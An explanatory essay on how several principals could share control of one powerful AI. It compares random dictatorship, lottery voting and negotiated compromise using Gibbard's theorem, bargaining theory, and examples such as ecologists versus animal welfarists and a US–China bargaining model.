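# Lotteries over control or negotiated compromise: how several principals might share one AI

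## The choice between a draw and a deal

When several people or groups have a claim on one powerful AI system and disagree about what it should do, they can hold a random draw that gives one of them full control, or look for a single policy that each of them prefers to the draw. Choosing between these methods is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn conflicting preferences into one decision. Much of the thinking about this problem has nothing to do with AI, but AI makes it more important because one system can affect everyone at once. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat alignment, or fitting such a system's behaviour to what people want, as a social choice problem that current practice mostly avoids. Developers pool judgments from many annotators and train one model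 on the result, without first deciding how to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

A party with a claim of this kind is a principal: a person, group or value system whose aims the shared AI should serve.

### Two principals and one AI

Suppose two groups must jointly set the aims of an AI powerful enough to decide the fate of every wild place on Earth. Deep ecologists want ecosystems to stay as they are, despite all the suffering of wild animals. Animal welfarists want to end most of that suffering, even if it means losing most habitats. The groups have equal claims, and each values its own ideal at 100 and the other's at 0. The example is adapted from *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), where the two sides instead race to build the AI, each with an even chance of winning.

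The two groups could hold a lottery over control by tossing a coin, with the winner taking full control. Each group would receive 100 if it won and 0 if it lost, so its expected payoff is 50. Theorists use the term "random dictatorship" for a rule that draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite option.

The welfarists and ecologists could instead agree on one policy. In Tomasik's version, the welfarists get rid of 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects on which no large animal depends. Some of everything survives, and robots and simulated animals that do not suffer make up part of the loss. Tomasik supposes that each group would value this at about 60. The figure is made up, but the reason behind it is general. The ecologists care more about variety and majestic animals than about the number of termites,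 so the welfarists can get much of what they want while the ecologists lose little. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, uses the term "hybrid good" in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* for something that serves two sets of values at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could share a society whose members have plenty of both. Two believers who worship different gods have no such option, even though their outlooks are more alike.

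A third option is to divide control. Each group could take half of the land and have the AI run it as that group likes (partition), or the groups could control all of it in alternate decades (time-sharing). Time-sharing would work badly here, because an ecosystem that the welfarists dismantle in their decade will not be there for the ecologists in the next. With a partition, the welfarists would still mind what happened on the ecologists' half. In other cases, division can satisfy everyone. Forethought imagines a majority with ordinary tastes that keeps the Milky Way while a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, settles every other reachable galaxy. Both groups come close to the best future they can conceive of.

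Or the groups could negotiate, knowing that they will toss the coin if they can't agree. Neither would accept a deal worth less than 50 to it, so any deal they reach is at least as good for both as the toss. The best-known procedure of this type is proportional chances voting, which *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) recommends for a person unsure which moral theory is right.

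### Putting a gamble and a certainty on one scale

Whether a certain 60 is better than a coin toss between 100 and 0 depends on what the numbers mean. If they showed only the order of preference, the compromise could be assigned any number between 0 and 100, and comparing it with the coin toss would be meaningless. Expected utility theory avoids this problem by deriving the numbers from choices among gambles.

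Suppose the ecologists can choose between the compromise for certain and a ticket that brings their own ideal with some probability and the welfarists' ideal otherwise. If the ticket wins 90 per cent of the time, they take the ticket. If it wins 10 per cent of the time, they take the compromise. At some probability in between, they are indifferent. If that probability is 60 per cent, the compromise has a utility of 60 on a scale where the welfarists' ideal is 0 and their own is 100. The utility of any gamble is then the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. The coin toss between the two ideals therefore has a utility of 50, so a group that rates the compromise at 60 has, in effect, already said that it prefers the compromise to the toss.

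Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) build their scale the same way in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, but concede that some views do not fit it. For example, a party that judged each gamble by its worst result, rather than by an average, would put the coin toss at 0 whatever the odds.

The ecologists' 60 and the welfarists' 60 also can't be compared directly, since each group fixed its own 0 and its own 100. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, illustrate the problem with Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus, the feuding Roman consuls of 59 BC, who had to share one set of policies. In their example, a change that raises Caesar's score from 0.8 to 1 lowers Bibulus's from about 0.4 to 0, and one cannot tell from these figures alone whether the loss outweighs the gain. Echenique and Núñez therefore propose a common scale, which scores a policy for each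 consul by the fraction of all possible policies he likes no better than that one. Choosing between a draw and a deal often doesn't require a common scale, because if each group prefers the compromise on its own scale, nobody needs to convert one scale into the other.

### Before and after the toss

An arrangement can be judged ex ante, by its expected results before the draw, or ex post, by what each party actually gets. The coin toss gives each group an expected 50 ex ante, but ex post one group gets 100 and the other gets 0. Newberry and Ord, who like lotteries on theoretical grounds, concede that a lottery may be less attractive ex post if an option that almost everyone rejects happens to win.

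One arrangement Pareto-dominates another if nobody is worse off under it and somebody is better off. The compromise, worth 60 to each group, dominates the coin toss ex ante, because the toss has an expected value of 50 for each. It does not dominate the toss ex post, because the group that would have won gets 60 instead of 100. If the compromise were worth only 40 to each group, the toss would dominate it ex ante.

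The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. If the fallback is a fair coin toss, that is 50 each. Suppose instead that failure leads to a race to build the AI, which the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. They will refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them, while the welfarists will accept anything above 20. Tomasik accepts the uncomfortable consequence that when the fallback is a contest, bargains reflect power rather than any notion of an equal say. The odds in a draw can instead reflect each side's claims, provided that the stronger side agrees to the draw.

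How much a party values a share of the resources depends on its returns. If a party values control of everything at 100 and has linear returns, it values half at 50. With concave returns, each further unit adds less than the one before, so half is worth more than 50. For example, it is worth about 71 if value grows with the square root of the share. With convex returns, each further unit adds more than the one before, so half is worth less than 50. For example, it is worth 25 if value grows with the square of the share.

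The coin toss is worth 50 to each party, so these figures give the three parties different preferences. The party with concave returns would much rather have its half for certain. The linear party is indifferent, like Tomasik's pair of agents, one wanting only paperclips and the other only staples, who don't care whether they split the universe two to one or gamble for all of it at the same odds. The convex party prefers to gamble. Tomasik describes someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, and who would therefore take an even chance of all the reachable matter over a guarantee of half. He thinks such agents are rare.

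### The same choice inside one person

A single person can face a similar problem under moral uncertainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, James, who has a fixed budget and two causes, poverty and animal welfare. He gives some credence to a moral theory on which animal suffering counts for little and some to a theory on which it counts for a great deal. The two theories are roughly like the two groups sharing the AI, with James's degrees of belief in place of the groups' claims. This comparison is established, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) devote a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* to the analogy with social choice.

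James has the same four arrangements to choose from. He could let a coin weighted by his credences pick the theory that directs the whole budget. He could split the money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that real philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like a proportional split. He could look for a project that does fairly well by both theories. Newberry and Ord support this with an example similar to that of the ecologists and the welfarists, in which each of two options is excellent on one theory and "barely conscionable" on the other. They find it intuitive that neither option will do, and that something moderately good on both theories would be more appropriate. Finally, he could follow Newberry and Ord's own proposal, which is to imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to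 his credence in it, and do whatever the delegates would settle on after bargaining under the threat of a lottery.

The analogy between moral theories and rival groups fails because theories cannot fight each other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical", and no fact about the world determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The philosopher has to choose a disagreement point, which could be the worst result available on each theory, the weighted draw, or doing nothing. When two groups both want the AI, what happens if they fail to agree is a matter of fact, and one side can deliberately make it worse. Forethought gives the example of a negotiator who cares nothing for animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them to extract resources from someone who does care.

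Newberry and Ord let imaginary delegates for moral theories negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, then give victory to the option with the most votes. This keeps the incentive to compromise and removes the risk of a freak result, but members of a real parliament would soon realize that there was no lottery. Newberry and Ord suggest that similar stipulations could remove the incentive to misstate one's preferences, a problem in most voting systems. Unlike a theory, however, an actual faction can keep secrets, and no one can stipulate those away.

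Also, once James has acted on his decision, no moral theory can take the money back, but a group that ends up in control of the AI might well break its word. Tomasik warns that compromise needs robust mechanisms to enforce it, and that these are hardest to establish when one faction controls everything and faces no opposition. Forethought is more hopeful and expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, but this is a forecast about technology that does not exist yet. Arguments from the study of moral uncertainty are therefore a good guide to which arrangements would be worth more to whom, but a poor guide to whether rivals would report their values honestly or stand by the outcome.

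### Agreements that contain a draw

Parties can negotiate their way to a lottery. Suppose the best middle policy the ecologists and the welfarists can devise is worth only 40 to each, and they are considering a plan that gives it some probability. If they take ten percentage points of probability from the middle policy and give five to each group's ideal, each group loses 4 (a tenth of 40) and gains 5 (a twentieth of 100). Both groups want this change, and they will want to keep shifting probability in this way until the middle policy has none left. Echenique and Núñez work through a case of this form with the two consuls, and their method selects a lottery between the two men's favourite outcomes as the compromise.

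Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reach a similar result with the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Suppose the only options are the ecologists' ideal and the welfarists' ideal, and each group gets 0 if bargaining fails. A fair coin gives a product of 50 times 50, or 2,500, while a coin that favours one side by 60 to 40 gives only 2,400. With equal weights the solution is therefore the fair coin, and with unequal weights it is a coin biased to match them. In both cases this is the same lottery that random dictatorship would use. But if there is a third option worth 70 to each side, the solution selects it outright for any division of weight between 30–70 and 70–30.

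Blended policies also make the distinction between a draw and a deal less sharp. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features of the AI's choices, a single blended model can give everyone the same expected result as picking one person at random and deploying that person's ideal model. The two options are equal only before the draw. Afterward, anyone who wasn't picked may have to live with a model far from anything they wanted, whereas the blended model leaves nobody in that position.

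The remaining dispute is over drawing lots for total control before anyone has looked for an arrangement that all would prefer. Defenders and critics of such a draw disagree about how quickly the value of extra resources falls off for the parties that matter, and so about how much there is to gain from a deal. They also disagree about whether an equal chance beforehand makes up for getting nothing afterwards, and whether the losers would honour the result once the winner had the AI. One advantage of the draw is that nobody gains by lying about their favourite option, because chance alone decides whether it is picked. The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed this point into a theorem. Evidence on how far people accept such results in practice has to come from experiments and the history of societies that have used lotteries.

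## The case for giving each principal a chance of full control

Random dictatorship needs only slips of paper and a hat. Each principal writes down its favourite option, and the option on a randomly drawn slip becomes policy. If n principals have equal claims, each slip has a 1 in n chance of being drawn. If their claims are unequal, each principal gets a weight, and that weight is the chance of drawing its slip. The weights add up to 1. A computer can run the weighted version by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces as long as the weights and picking a point at random. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a point at 0.62 lands in the second piece, so the second principal's favourite wins. On paper, principals with larger weights can get extra ballots, as Saunders (2010) notes in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. Either way, an option's chance of winning is the combined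 weight of everyone who named it.

### Why a lie never pays

Suppose developers, who want to farm and build on the wild land, join the ecologists and the welfarists as a third group. The options are now to preserve the ecosystems, reform them so that animals suffer less, or develop the land. The groups rank these options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
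| Ecologists | Preserve | Reform | Develop |
| Welfarists | Reform | Develop | Preserve |
| Developers | Develop | Reform | Preserve |

Under plurality voting, the option with the most votes wins. Suppose that a tie leaves the land as it is. If everyone votes honestly, each option gets one vote and the land stays wild, which is the worst result for the developers. The developers can get their second choice by voting dishonestly for reform, which then wins by two votes to one.

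Now suppose each of the three groups writes an option on a slip and they draw one slip at random. The developers value development at 100, reform at 60 and preservation at 0. If they honestly write "development", and the other groups write "reform" and "preservation", each option has a one-third chance and the developers' expected payoff is about 53. If they write "reform" instead, reform has a two-thirds chance and preservation has one third, so their expected payoff falls to 40. Their slip matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so writing anything other than their favourite can only lower their expected payoff, whatever the other groups write.

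Adding chance to a voting rule doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the groups keep plurality voting but break ties by lot. Honest voting again gives the developers about 53, but voting for reform gives them a guaranteed 60, so they still have a reason to lie.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Without such a rule, rivals for control of a powerful AI can have a great deal to gain from a successful lie. With one, they don't need to spy on each other or guess how the others will vote.

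### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that any non-random voting rule with three or more possible outcomes either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, examined rules in which voters' rankings of the options determine each option's probability of winning. He counted a rule as strategyproof only if no voter could raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking.

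The result that matters here is a corollary that Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. It has four conditions:

- There are at least three options.
- Every voter ranks them strictly, without ties.
- The rule is strategyproof.
- An option has no chance of winning if everyone ranks some other option above it.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a random dictatorship, with weights that do not depend on how anyone votes. If the rule also treats all voters alike, the weights must be equal.

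With only two options, an ordinary majority vote would meet the other conditions. Without the condition about unanimously worse options, there would be other strategyproof rules too. One of Gibbard's examples is to draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by lying, but both of the options drawn may be ones that everybody dislikes.

The proof starts with a voter who moves option y from just below option x on a ballot to just above it. Under a strategyproof rule, this swap can only shift probability from x to y. If it also changed the total chance of the options ranked above both, a voter who valued all of those at close to 1 and everything else at close to 0 would submit whichever order gave the higher total, even if it was false. The swap also can't lower y's chance and raise x's, because a voter who preferred x would then gain by falsely ranking y above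 it.

Gibbard next shows that the amount of probability shifted has two parts, one that depends only on the ballot of the voter who makes the swap and one that depends only on how all the voters rank x against y. Adding up these effects over all possible swaps gives his main theorem, that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either uses a single voter's ballot or chooses between two fixed options.

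The condition about unanimously worse options then leaves only a lottery over dictators. A rule that chooses only between x and y cannot be part of the lottery, because it has to pick one of them even when everyone prefers z to both. A rule that uses only one voter's ballot must always pick that voter's favourite. If it sometimes picked y when that voter preferred x, it would still pick y when everyone else preferred x too, because their ballots don't affect it.

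In 1980, the economist Aanund Hylland showed that this result holds even when voters report numerical utilities instead of rankings, and so can show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Under conditions much like Gibbard's, random dictatorship is still the only strategyproof rule. In the original example, the ecologists and the welfarists might want a rule that picks the compromise if both rate it at 60 and tosses a coin if both rate it at 40, but no such rule can be strategyproof. Random dictatorship gives voters no reason to lie because it ignores everything except their first choices, which is also why it can miss a compromise that everyone would have preferred to the draw.

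Ties cause a different problem. Suppose the developers don't care which of two coasts they build on, while the other groups care a great deal. If the developers win, they might ruin the coast the others value more, for no benefit to themselves. A common remedy is to draw an order instead of a single winner, so that each group chooses among the options that the groups before it like equally. This prevents the pointless loss and gives no one a reason to lie about their preferences, but a different lottery can still be better for some voters and worse for none. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the rule to ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even if strategyproofness is weakened considerably. Real principals are indifferent about many things, so the theorem supporting random dictatorship fits them less neatly than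 it fits voters with a short list of candidates.

### Power in proportion to support

In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, the American legal scholar Akhil Amar (1984) imagined a legislature in which citizens vote in local districts and officials draw one ballot at random in each to decide who takes the seat. A candidate with 60 per cent of the vote has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Amar favoured this system mainly because he thought it fair to minorities. It also gives candidates a reason to please voters, unlike the ancient Athenian practice of filling offices by lot from a pool of citizens.

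When Amar wrote, Black Americans made up about 12 per cent of the US population and held about 1 per cent of elected offices. He blamed the voting rules. A minority of 40 per cent can lose every seat if its members are spread evenly across the districts. Under lottery voting, it would win about four seats in ten wherever its members lived. A party with 5 per cent support in every district would have about a 90 per cent chance of winning between two and eight seats in a legislature of 100, and a chance below 0.6 per cent of winning none.

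Under lottery voting, redrawing the districts would not change how many seats a party could expect, as long as each district had the same number of voters. Under majority voting, a party with 26 per cent of the voters could in theory win most of the seats if its supporters lived in the right districts.

Splitting one view into several doesn't change its chances either. If ecologists with a weight of 0.4 divide into forest ecologists with 0.25 and ocean ecologists with 0.15, their combined chance is still 0.4. Under plurality voting, the division might cost them the election. If every distinct value system got an equal chance, it would double their odds, giving other groups a reason to split too. The protection therefore depends on giving weight to people or their claims rather than to each listed view. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional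 consensus*, list resistance to such cloning as a basic requirement for a voting method. They also point out that a faction can hold seats in proportion to its votes without having proportional power. With 49 per cent of a legislature, it may be unable to influence any decision if the other 51 per cent always vote together.

Saunders bases much of his defence of lottery voting on permanent minorities of this kind. He extends Amar's proposal from choosing representatives to deciding issues directly. In one example, a society faces four decisions, and each time three quarters of its members want to save money and one quarter want to protect beauty and the environment. Majority rule gives the larger camp all four. Tossing a coin each time would give the smaller camp two on average, which is more than its numbers seem to justify. Drawing a ballot at random each time would give it one on average.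 Saunders draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that people who can't have results in proportion to their claims can have chances in that proportion instead. In *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (2009), Saunders defends the same principle for cases where a rescuer can save only one of two groups of different sizes.

Saunders accepts that fewer people get their way under such an arrangement. Suppose five people disagree with three over eight decisions. Under majority rule, the five win every time, so people get what they voted for 40 times in total. If the groups share the decisions in proportion to their numbers, the total drops to 34, but nobody loses every time.

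Lottery voting also gives every group a reason to win converts. Saunders imagines a debate that changes a split of 90 to 10 into one of 60 to 40. The minority has persuaded nearly a third of the population, which gains it nothing under majority rule but raises its chance of winning from 10 to 40 per cent under lottery voting. Amar makes a similar point about a politician with 60 per cent support who is considering an appeal to new voters. The appeal has a 90 per cent chance of adding 30 points to his support and a 10 per cent chance of losing him 30. Under majority rule he probably won't make it, because he is already sure to win. Under lottery voting he has good reason to, because on average it raises his chance of winning.

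Unlike Echenique and Núñez's method, a lottery needs no common scale for comparing different groups' utilities. A group can't improve its chance of control by claiming that its values matter a million times more than anyone else's. Somebody still has to decide who counts as a principal and how much weight each one has, and the theorem doesn't determine either.

The groups also don't have to negotiate under a lottery. Negotiations can favor whoever is willing to hold out longest or make the most frightening threat. The negotiator in Forethought's example, who threatens to mistreat animals, has no deal to influence if a lottery will settle the matter. He could still try to bully the other side into changing its ballot, but he can't check whether it has complied if the ballot is secret.

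### How much to leave to chance

Gibbard did not regard his theorem as a recommendation. He thought drawing a ballot leaves too much to chance, and he called any rule of the type his main theorem permits "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. He believed he had shown how much a decision rule must sacrifice to secure honesty.

Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions, which give a rough idea of how much a lottery lowers average satisfaction. They measured each voter's satisfaction on a scale from 0 per cent for their least favourite option to 100 per cent for their favourite. Satisfaction averaged about 67 per cent under plurality voting and 57 per cent when a random ballot decided. These figures depend on assumptions about the simulated voters, and an average can hide the damage from one very bad draw.

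Designers can reduce the role of chance only by giving up some protection against lying. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that any rule that respects unanimity and limits the role of chance either has a dictator or is open to manipulation in a strong sense.

Saunders replies that drawing a ballot differs from picking an option at random, because somebody must have thought the winning option was the best available. Good and bad luck also tend to even out over many decisions. Amar relies on the same averaging across legislative seats, so he would not use lottery voting to elect a governor. If 2 per cent of voters support eccentrics, one eccentric among fifty legislators can do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. Heitzig and Simmons give the example of a newly married couple. Few people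 would toss a coin to decide which spouse should be dictator of the household, but tossing one for each of the couple's many everyday decisions would be less objectionable.

A draw for total control of a powerful AI is much more like electing a governor than a legislature. A party with 5 per cent support, which was almost certain to win a few seats in Amar's legislature, would have a 95 per cent chance of getting nothing. Amar also thinks that a majority will treat a minority more kindly if the minority might win the next election, but after a draw for permanent control there is no next election. Saunders thinks lottery voting suits conflicts between rival groups in which no option is terrible, and that it is probably easier to justify when people trust each other and the stakes are fairly small, as when friends choose a restaurant. A single draw for very high stakes would still protect against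 lying and give each side a chance of winning proportional to its support.

Repeated draws would restore the averaging, but they would also give the losers a reason to keep demanding another draw. Amar rejects lottery voting on individual bills because the losing side could bring its proposal back the next day. Saunders suggests that when people vote on a policy, they could also decide how long it should be safe from challenge. Each side would have to weigh the security it would want if it won against the time it might be stuck with a policy it disliked if it lost.

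### When a small group's victory would be a disaster

Suppose 1 per cent of the principals hold values that all the others find monstrous. Under random dictatorship, they have a 1 per cent chance of controlling everything. If there are ten such groups, the chance that one of them wins is 10 per cent.

A single group with a small chance of winning can make the lottery unacceptable to everyone else. Suppose two mainstream groups each have 49.5 per cent of the weight, and each values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0. A monstrous group has the remaining 1 per cent, and both mainstream groups value its victory at −10,000. The lottery's expected value for each mainstream group is then 49.5 minus 100, or −50.5, so either would rather give the other full control than take part.

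Saunders answers that the policies of a group like the Ku Klux Klan are wrong because they are unjust, not because few people support them. We would not want them even if the Klan won a majority. Many democracies allow courts to strike down laws that violate basic rights, and a society that used lottery voting could do the same. Heitzig and Simmons similarly assume that someone has removed any option that violates basic rights before the voting begins.

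If the list of excluded outcomes is fixed in advance, the rule remains strategyproof, because each principal does best by naming its favourite among the options still allowed. The rule becomes less proportional, however, because the monstrous group can use its 1 per cent chance only for something that others can tolerate. Deciding who writes the list is harder. Suppose the ecologists, welfarists and developers can exclude an option by a vote of two to one. The welfarists and developers both rank preservation last, so both have a strong reason to declare it monstrous. The ecologists would then have to name reform, which would have a two-thirds chance of winning. On the earlier figures, this would raise the developers' expected payoff from about 53 to about 73. Gibbard's theorem implies that no voting procedure can entirely remove this problem. If votes settle both the list and the winner,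 and the result ever differs from a random dictatorship, the procedure must sometimes reward lying or adopt something that everyone thinks worse than an alternative.

A minimum level of support is easier to apply because nobody has to judge which values are monstrous. Amar suggests that a candidate might need more than about 1 per cent of the vote to enter the draw, mainly to stop people from voting for themselves in the hope of winning office. Saunders considers a threshold of 10 per cent, noting that many countries with proportional representation already use thresholds of 5 to 10 per cent. He concedes that a threshold may make the system less democratic or less equal.

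A threshold also makes lying worthwhile. Suppose 61 voters support one party, 30 support a second and 9 support a third, and a party needs 10 votes to enter the draw. The third party is excluded, so the second has 30 chances in 91, or about 33 per cent. Supporters of the third party who prefer the second to the first would do better to vote for the second. Alternatively, one supporter of the second party could switch to the third, bringing it to 10 votes. The two smaller parties would then have a combined chance of 39 per cent, so the switch makes sense if their supporters like each other's policies nearly as much as their own.

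A threshold also penalises views whose supporters split. A party with 16 per cent support has at least a 16 per cent chance of control if it stays together, but none if it divides into two equal halves. In an extreme case, thirty groups with 3 per cent each could all miss the threshold, leaving full control to a single group with the remaining 10 per cent. Nor does a threshold reliably protect against dangerous groups, since it would admit a murderous movement with 12 per cent support while excluding a harmless sect with 4 per cent.

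The groups could also agree in advance to limit what the winner can do to the losers. For instance, every group might keep some territory, or torture might be banned. If such a guarantee changed everyone else's payoff under the monstrous group's victory from −10,000 to −20, a 1 per cent chance of that victory would lower their expected payoff by only 0.2. If the guarantees are fixed before the vote and do not depend on what anyone reports, nobody gains by lying, and each principal's odds of winning stay in proportion to its weight. But the winner no longer gets full control, and the limits apply to harmless winners as well as dangerous ones.

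Tailoring the guarantees to each group's needs would bring back the incentive to lie. If the rule promised every loser a result worth at least 20 on its own scale, a group could claim that anything short of its ideal was worth only 10. Hylland's theorem rules out a general fix, since a rule that used these reports to change the result would no longer be a random dictatorship. Guarantees would also have to be enforced against a faction that controls everything, a problem Tomasik raises for compromises.

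Saunders also suggests having more faith in voters. Some people vote for extremists only as a protest because they assume those candidates can't win. He cites a Palestinian voter who told a newspaper in 2006 that he had voted for Hamas only to shock the rival Fatah party. People might choose more carefully if any ballot could decide the outcome. This would reduce protest votes for extremists, but not sincere ones.

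Saunders acknowledges that lottery voting may encourage extreme demands in another way, because a group has no reason to accept half of what it wants if it has a chance of getting all of it. He suggests that voting in public would help, since people would have to defend unreasonable demands openly, and groups could trade votes and check that the others had kept their promises. But public votes would also make it easier to reward or punish people for how they voted, and voters under that pressure may no longer be free to name their real favourite.

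## The case for compromise

A random ballot uses only each principal's first choice, while a deal can also reflect how much each principal would give up, and for what. Tomasik gives two reasons why a deal can leave everyone better off than a draw. Most parties benefit less from each additional unit of resources, so a guaranteed share is worth more to them than the same percentage chance of getting everything. And parties with different values rarely care most about the same things, so each can give way on what matters less to it.

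### What a guarantee is worth

Suppose a party can have either a chance w of controlling everything or a guaranteed share w of control. Its expected share is w either way. Let u(x) be the value to the party of a share x, scaled so that controlling nothing has value 0 and controlling everything has value 1.

If returns are concave, the graph of u bends downwards, so it never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. Draw the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Above the point w, the line has height w, which is also the expected value of the gamble:

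w × u(1) + (1 − w) × u(0) = w

The graph's height at w is u(w), the value of the guaranteed share. Since the graph is never below the line, u(w) is at least w, and it is greater than w if the graph bends everywhere and w is strictly between 0 and 1. This is Jensen's inequality for a gamble with two results. By the general version, a party with concave returns never prefers a gamble to its average result.

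If a party's utility is the square root of its share, a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for an even chance of everything. The advantage of a guarantee is proportionally larger for weaker parties. A guaranteed tenth is worth about 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a 10 per cent chance of everything.

The room for a deal depends on each party's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed share that it values exactly as much as the gamble. For the square-root party, a probability w of winning everything is worth a guaranteed share of w squared, so an even chance is worth a quarter. Two such parties with even chances would each settle for anything over a quarter, which leaves half of the total to bargain over. Ten such parties with equal chances would each settle for just over 1 per cent.

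A deal can help even if only one side has concave returns. Suppose a party with linear returns and the square-root party have even chances in the draw. The linear party needs more than half to agree to a deal, but the other needs only a little over a quarter, so both gain from a 60–40 split in the linear party's favor. The split is worth 0.6 to the linear party and about 0.63 to the square-root party, compared with an expected 0.5 each from the draw. Tomasik compares this to insurance. A homeowner minds the risk of a house fire much more than an insurance company does, so both gain when the company takes on the risk for a fee.

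The gains are largest for people whose wishes need few resources to satisfy. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for the rest of the universe. If a thousand such people draw lots for control of everything, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting her copy. A deal could give all of them a copy and leave nearly all other resources unused.

Jensen's inequality applies most directly when parties care only about their own share and can divide the resource without reducing its value. Half the land may be worth much less than u(0.5) to the animal welfarists, because they would still mind the suffering on the ecologists' half.

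### A bargain between two great powers

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this argument to the United States and China. Suppose both expect advanced AI to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost all future resources, and both think each country is equally likely to win. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

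Forethought assumes that each country has logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. If 1 unit is worth 0 and 10 units are worth 1, then 100 units are worth 2 and 10,000 are worth 4. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 is therefore worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times that guaranteed amount.

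Each country would accept anything over 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to bargain over. The surplus shrinks as the odds become more lopsided. If the United States has a probability p of winning, its certainty equivalent is 10 to the power 4p, and China's is 10 to the power 4(1 − p). The surplus is 10,000 units minus these two amounts.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus as a share of the total |
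|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 units | 100 units | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 units | 2.5 units | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 units | 1.6 units | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 units | 1.1 units | 8.8% |

The surplus shrinks as the winner becomes more certain, because the deal is a form of insurance and there is less risk to insure against. An even split suits both countries as long as the United States' chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. At 99 per cent, a deal is still possible in theory, but the United States would demand about 91 per cent of everything.

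Waiting also reduces the surplus on average, even when nobody knows which way the odds will move. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, which makes the surplus about 84 per cent of the total. News will soon move this chance to either 70 or 90 per cent, with equal probability. At 70 per cent, the surplus would rise to about 94 per cent, but at 90 per cent it would fall to about 60 per cent, so the average after the news is about 77 per cent. The average is lower because the surplus is a concave function of the odds, so Jensen's inequality applies again.

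The leading country may still be tempted to hold out, because the amount it could demand rises on average as the odds become clearer. Forethought replies that the weaker country can offer it a larger share now, drawn from the surplus that delay would destroy.

These figures depend heavily on logarithmic utility. With square-root utility, the same even gamble would be worth about 2,550 guaranteed units. An even split would still be much better, but it would be worth about twice as much as the gamble instead of fifty times as much.

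Forethought also assumes that both countries agree on the odds. Tomasik lists disagreement about who would win as one possible reason rivals fight when they could settle. In Forethought's model, only a lot of overconfidence would prevent a deal. If each country thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would demand about 3,981 units, and an even split would still satisfy both. At 95 per cent, they would together demand more than 12,000 units, and no deal could satisfy both.

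The calculation assumes that the stronger country would keep its word, and it leaves out any downside to committing early. Forethought worries mainly that people may sign away too much in early deals, before they understand the world that advanced AI will create or have thought enough about their own values.

### Caring most about different things

In Tomasik's main example, ecologists and animal welfarists each prefer a compromise worth 60 to a random draw worth 50, and part of that gain comes from their different priorities. Suppose the ecologists put 60 of their 100 points on large animals and the variety of species, and 40 on the number of insects. The welfarists put 40 points on ending the suffering of large animals and 60 on ending that of insects. If the ecologists keep the large animals and the welfarists get rid of most of the insects, each side scores 60. Every point counts equally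 here, so the gain doesn't depend on diminishing returns.

Tomasik shows this on a graph, with a policy's value to the ecologists on one axis and its value to the welfarists on the other. Lotteries between the two sides' ideal policies form a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). If the sides can trade what they care about less for what they care about more, the best available policies form a curve that bulges outwards beyond this line. For every lottery, there is then some policy that both sides prefer. The bulge disappears only if the two sets of values are complete opposites.

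Tomasik makes the same point with two AI projects that are indifferent to risk. One wants to make paperclips and needs planets rich in iron and carbon. The other wants to run simulations of happy lives and needs the energy of stars. Each can treat its chance of winning the race as a guaranteed share of every planet and star. They can then trade the shares they need less for those they need more, and both do better than they would by racing.

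Parties may also value resources most in different circumstances. Forethought describes Ava and Ben, who will each have 50 units of resources whether or not a certain moral theory turns out to be right. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is right, in which case resources can do a hundred times as much good, but only Ava cares about that. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is right, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is wrong. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and Ava's expected impact, by her own measure, rises from 545 to about 1,040. Ava can't gain much more from Ben, because he has only 50 units to give.

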